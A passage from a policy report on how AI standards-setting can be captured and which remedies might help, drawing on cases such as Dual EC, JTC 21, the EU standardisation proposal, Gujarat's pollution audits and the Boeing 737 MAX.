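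Lobbyists can also influence numerical limits that legislatures write into law. The truck weight limits in Stigler's study were state laws, and they partly reflected the railroads' interests. Moving a decision from a standards committee to a legislature makes the lobbying easier for journalists and voters to follow, but doesn't stop it.

A legislature that can't agree on a pass mark could still restrict how a committee calculates the score. In the earlier robustness example, a law requiring developers to publish the worst result beside the average would have exposed the system's weakness to deliberate attacks, even without a pass mark.

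### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators or officials to decide again, but its record against secret influence is mixed. The NSA used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress extended the section several times while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection when the section next came up for renewal, in June 2015, so the deadline helped, but only after the public knew about the programme.

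Dual EC is a less encouraging case. NIST reissued the standard with the algorithm still in it in January 2012, more than four years after Shumow and Ferguson's public warning. A scheduled renewal would probably also have kept the algorithm unless someone had required NIST to answer the objections in writing.

Expiry dates also make it harder for companies to plan, and each renewal gives lobbyists another chance. They can make political redirection easier if a hostile government only has to wait. H.R. 9363 would let the legal basis of NIST's AI centre lapse after five years, so a future Congress could weaken the centre by doing nothing. It may be safer to put the expiry date on the legal reward, for example with a safe harbour that lapses unless a regulator confirms every few years that the standard behind it is still good enough.

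### Review and a public fallback

Reviewing standards before they take effect can stop bad ones from reaching companies. This has worked against visible industry influence. The European Commission refused to cite the lift standard with hard-to-read buttons and rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of its definition of risk. Review is less reliable when the influence is concealed. NIST knew about the possible backdoor in Dual EC and published the standard anyway.

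The review takes up a fairly small share of the total time. CEN and CENELEC's *Updated CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné* gives an average of 6.1 years from request to citation in 2024. The Commission's citation procedure accounted for 0.9 years of that, or about 15%, and by 2026 the Commission had cut it to 0.7 years. EN 18286 took only three months to go from adoption to citation.

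The Commission can threaten more credibly to reject a standard if it can issue common specifications, because these give companies something else to follow. It has used them, for example in 2022 for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV, but chose not to when JTC 21 missed its deadlines.

Common specifications shift power from standards committees to officials, so legislators usually attach conditions. A European Parliament summary of rules on electrical equipment describes several. The Commission could adopt common specifications only "as a last resort", and Parliament could send it a detailed explanation if it thought a specification was inadequate. The Commission's power to adopt them would also expire once the EU's revised standardisation law took effect.

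Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns in *Common Specifications* that extending common specifications to more laws before that reform is finished risks fragmentation and uncertainty. It adds that unresolved copyright questions could limit access to the texts. Hennessy and Mügge worry more broadly that the EU could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation if it uses its powers over standards bodies too freely. Experts may be less willing to volunteer for years of drafting if they expect officials to replace the result.

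### The Commission's proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the old law's problems, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies such as software. The proposal covers all products, but it combines several of the safeguards people have suggested for AI.

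The proposed regulation would set clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests and make common specifications a "targeted fallback measure", according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission could also use more specifications written elsewhere, and companies could rely on interim documents while a committee finished the full standard. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Expected savings are €300 million a year, according to Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (2026).

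JTC 21 missed two deadlines and kept its task, so clearer deadlines alone will probably do little. They would matter more if missing one reliably led to common specifications.

The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation, describes a duty to publish a list of all stakeholders who take part in developing each standard. With such a list, Corporate Europe Observatory would not have needed to search LinkedIn. The list will reveal more about influence if it names participants' employers and consultants' clients.

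The Commission would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law to implement the court rulings on access. Free access should help adoption, because a small firm can check whether a standard suits it before spending money. But standards bodies earn money from selling these documents, and someone will have to replace that income.

Three small-business organisations fear that the money will come out of the budget for their experts. In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they also object that the proposal seems to limit their role to standards requested in support of EU legislation. This could matter a lot for AI because many of JTC 21's standards build on international texts, so a representative who joined only for the European work would arrive after others had made many of the choices. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint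 position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated the call for stronger representation. The organisation depends on EU funding, so it has a direct interest in the outcome.

The proposal would also let the Commission send requests to standards bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ welcomes this because organisations that the EU doesn't formally recognise do much of the important work on software. C2PA might be a candidate if it met the conditions. A formal request would at least create a duty to publish who took part, but it would also give more legal weight to a consortium whose members have unequal power.

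The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal and may change any of this.

### Whether speed and participation conflict

Some of the two years the Commission wants to save can be cut without excluding anyone, because nobody debates the text during that time. Until 2025, CEN and CENELEC held finished standards and offered them for citation in quarterly batches, which took an average of 0.3 years. Ending this practice, together with the Commission's faster processing, saves about half a year.

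Saving the rest of the time will be harder. Getting from 6.1 years to four means saving 2.1 years, but the citation stage took only 1.2. Even eliminating that stage would leave at least 0.9 years to cut from requesting, drafting and voting, and people outside industry need time in those stages to have any influence. The non-profit expert who waited nine months for access to JTC 21's documents would lose far more from a shorter schedule than a company with a team already in place. JTC 21's exceptional measures of October 2025 also favoured people who were already active.

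Interim documents carry a similar risk. A company with a finished policy could offer it as the interim text, and the committee would then start from wording that other companies already used.

More participation can also save time, because an objection takes less time to resolve in the first month of drafting than at the final vote. Public-interest groups could raise their objections early if they had the money to attend from the start. The conflict between participation and speed is therefore partly avoidable, and funding and quick access to documents should come before shorter deadlines.

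### Names, minutes and comments

Publishing who proposed each clause lets outsiders look for patterns, such as seven delegates who report to the same manager. It is also one of the few safeguards that work against an intelligence agency. ISO's delegates knew that the NSA had designed Simon and Speck, so they could ask it harder questions than readers of NIST's 2006 standard could ask about Dual EC. The European Ombudsman has encouraged the Commission to seek more openness from the AI committee, but can't compel the Commission to do so.

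A published list can still mislead if its categories are too broad, as "independent" was in JTC 21's survey of its members. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about voluntary climate and energy standards, proposes precise definitions that separate the companies a standard will govern from civil society, affected communities and independent experts. It also asks standards bodies to disclose their funding and give industry no role in selecting non-industry representatives.

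Openness makes participants somewhat less free to speak. An engineer may hesitate to admit a product's weakness if her employer's customers can read the minutes. A committee could preserve much of the benefit of openness by publishing attendance, affiliations and written proposals while keeping spoken remarks anonymous.

Outsiders also have to do a lot of work to follow what is published. *Standards Transparency* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that a standards body can release every document and still leave people unable to tell which drafts matter or where the real discussion is happening. Large companies can pay someone to follow it all but small charities usually can't, so transparency may help the well-resourced most unless the committee also publishes plain summaries of what changed and why.

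### Paid seats

Paying public-interest groups to take part addresses industry dominance more directly. Galvagna suggests three ways to do this in the EU. The law could let more kinds of organisation receive funding and a guaranteed role. The Commission could give more of its existing grants for standards experts to people from civil society, including for work in national delegations. It could also fund a central hub that helps subject experts contribute without mastering the whole procedure.

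The cost is small compared with the reform's expected benefits. The EU gives its four main stakeholder organisations roughly €4 million a year for all their standards work. Doubling that would cost little more than 1% of the expected €300 million in annual savings, although those savings would go to different budgets.

The evidence that funding participants changes standards comes mostly from the participants. Civil society members of JTC 21 say they improved the protection of fundamental rights in its standards. But participants without a vote are easier to ignore, and Galvagna doubts that wider participation would be enough to settle the political and legal questions the AI Act leaves open. A union delegate can explain how a hiring tool harms workers, but has no more authority than an engineer to decide how much harm is acceptable.

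### Written reasons for each technical choice

For each important choice, a committee could record the options it considered, who proposed them and why it rejected the others. If it allowed ten attempts per task in a hacking test, it would also have to show how scores changed with 100 attempts. A reader could then see the effect of the choice without attending the meetings.

Because NIST had explained its security estimate for Kyber-512, Bernstein could challenge the calculation and NIST had to defend it in public. Stated reasons can still conceal influence, however. NIST's explanation for dropping NewHope closely followed a sentence from an NSA employee without attributing it. A record should therefore include the source of each reason.

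Reasons take time to write, and some will be rationalisations. Cryptographers can often avoid relying on them by holding open competitions and using constants that anyone can recalculate. The written record is more important in AI evaluation because evaluators usually have to rely on stated reasons.

### Auditors whom the client doesn't choose

These remedies protect the text of a standard, but even a good standard fails if the people who test products against it depend on the companies they test. Researchers have run an experiment on this problem, though it concerned pollution rather than AI.

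The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the 473 plants, selected at random, got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund. The rest continued under the old rules. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

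Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was exceeding the limit. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

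Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the result avoids the selection effects that complicate studies of voluntary programmes. But several things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new system's random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements.

Rechecking should work at least as well for AI, because an agency can keep a copy of a model and run the same test again, whereas a plant's emissions vary from day to day. If the agency rechecks one result in five, chosen at random, it has a 20% chance of catching an evaluator who fakes one result and an 89% chance of catching one who fakes ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The agency would need its own skilled testers and access to the model, and it would have to allow for some variation in the model's answers.

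Other parts of the Gujarat system carry over less well to AI. Its auditors measured pollution against an existing legal limit, whereas an AI evaluator can get very different scores for the same model by changing the number of attempts the model gets. Central payment removes the motive to choose the flattering score, but doesn't establish which score the public should care about.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has about five developers and few qualified evaluators. Random assignment therefore offers less protection, because every evaluator will work with the same developers again and may hope to sell them other services. A regulator could ban evaluators from selling those services for a few years, but it might lose some good evaluators.

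Better reports may also change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants, whereas under the White House accord the auditors report to the company's own board. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for the government to assign verifiers is closer to the Gujarat model. It would expose verifiers to political pressure instead, but choosing them at random and fixing their fees by law could limit that pressure.

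### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company helps certify its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify work on its behalf. While developing the MAX, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn this in time. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

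A 2020 report by the House transportation committee, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that some of Boeing's authorised employees knew of important problems but did not tell the FAA. It also cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before letting the company certify a critical system.

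Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so one disaster doesn't prove that delegation makes products more dangerous. Design mistakes and commercial pressure also contributed to the disaster, and FAA engineers might have missed the same flaw.

Like Boeing, European providers of hiring software assess their own systems, and no authority approves the staff who do it. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would at least work for a different company, though it would depend on the developer's fees. The MCAS case also suggests that developers should have to repeat an assessment when they make a system more capable, since the most dangerous version may not be the one officials first heard about.

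### Remedies and evidence

In the table, "historical" means past cases bear on whether a remedy works, and "absent" means the remedy could plausibly help but good evidence is lacking. A dash means the remedy isn't aimed at that failure.

| Remedy | Industry dominance | Concealed influence | Political redirection | Non-adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the statute | Historical, mixed: truck weights | – | Absent | – |
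| Expiry dates | Absent | Historical, mixed: phone records | Absent; may make it worse | – |
| Review before a standard takes effect | Historical, favourable: lifts, ISO/IEC 42001 | Historical, unfavourable: Dual EC | – | – |
| Common specifications as a fallback | Absent | – | Absent; may make it worse | Absent |
| Deadlines | – | – | – | Historical, unfavourable: JTC 21 |
| Free access to standards | Absent | – | – | Absent |
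| Published names, minutes and comments | Absent | Historical, favourable: Simon and Speck | Absent | – |
| Paid seats for public-interest groups | Historical, favourable, but mostly participants' own accounts | – | – | Absent |
| Written reasons | Absent | Historical, mixed: Kyber-512, NewHope | Absent | – |
| Open competitions | Absent | Historical, favourable: AES | – | Historical, favourable: AES |
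| Assigned, centrally paid and rechecked testers | Experimental, favourable: pollution audits in Gujarat | – | Absent; may make it worse | – |
| Critical checks kept by the regulator | Historical, favourable but indirect: Boeing | – | – | – |
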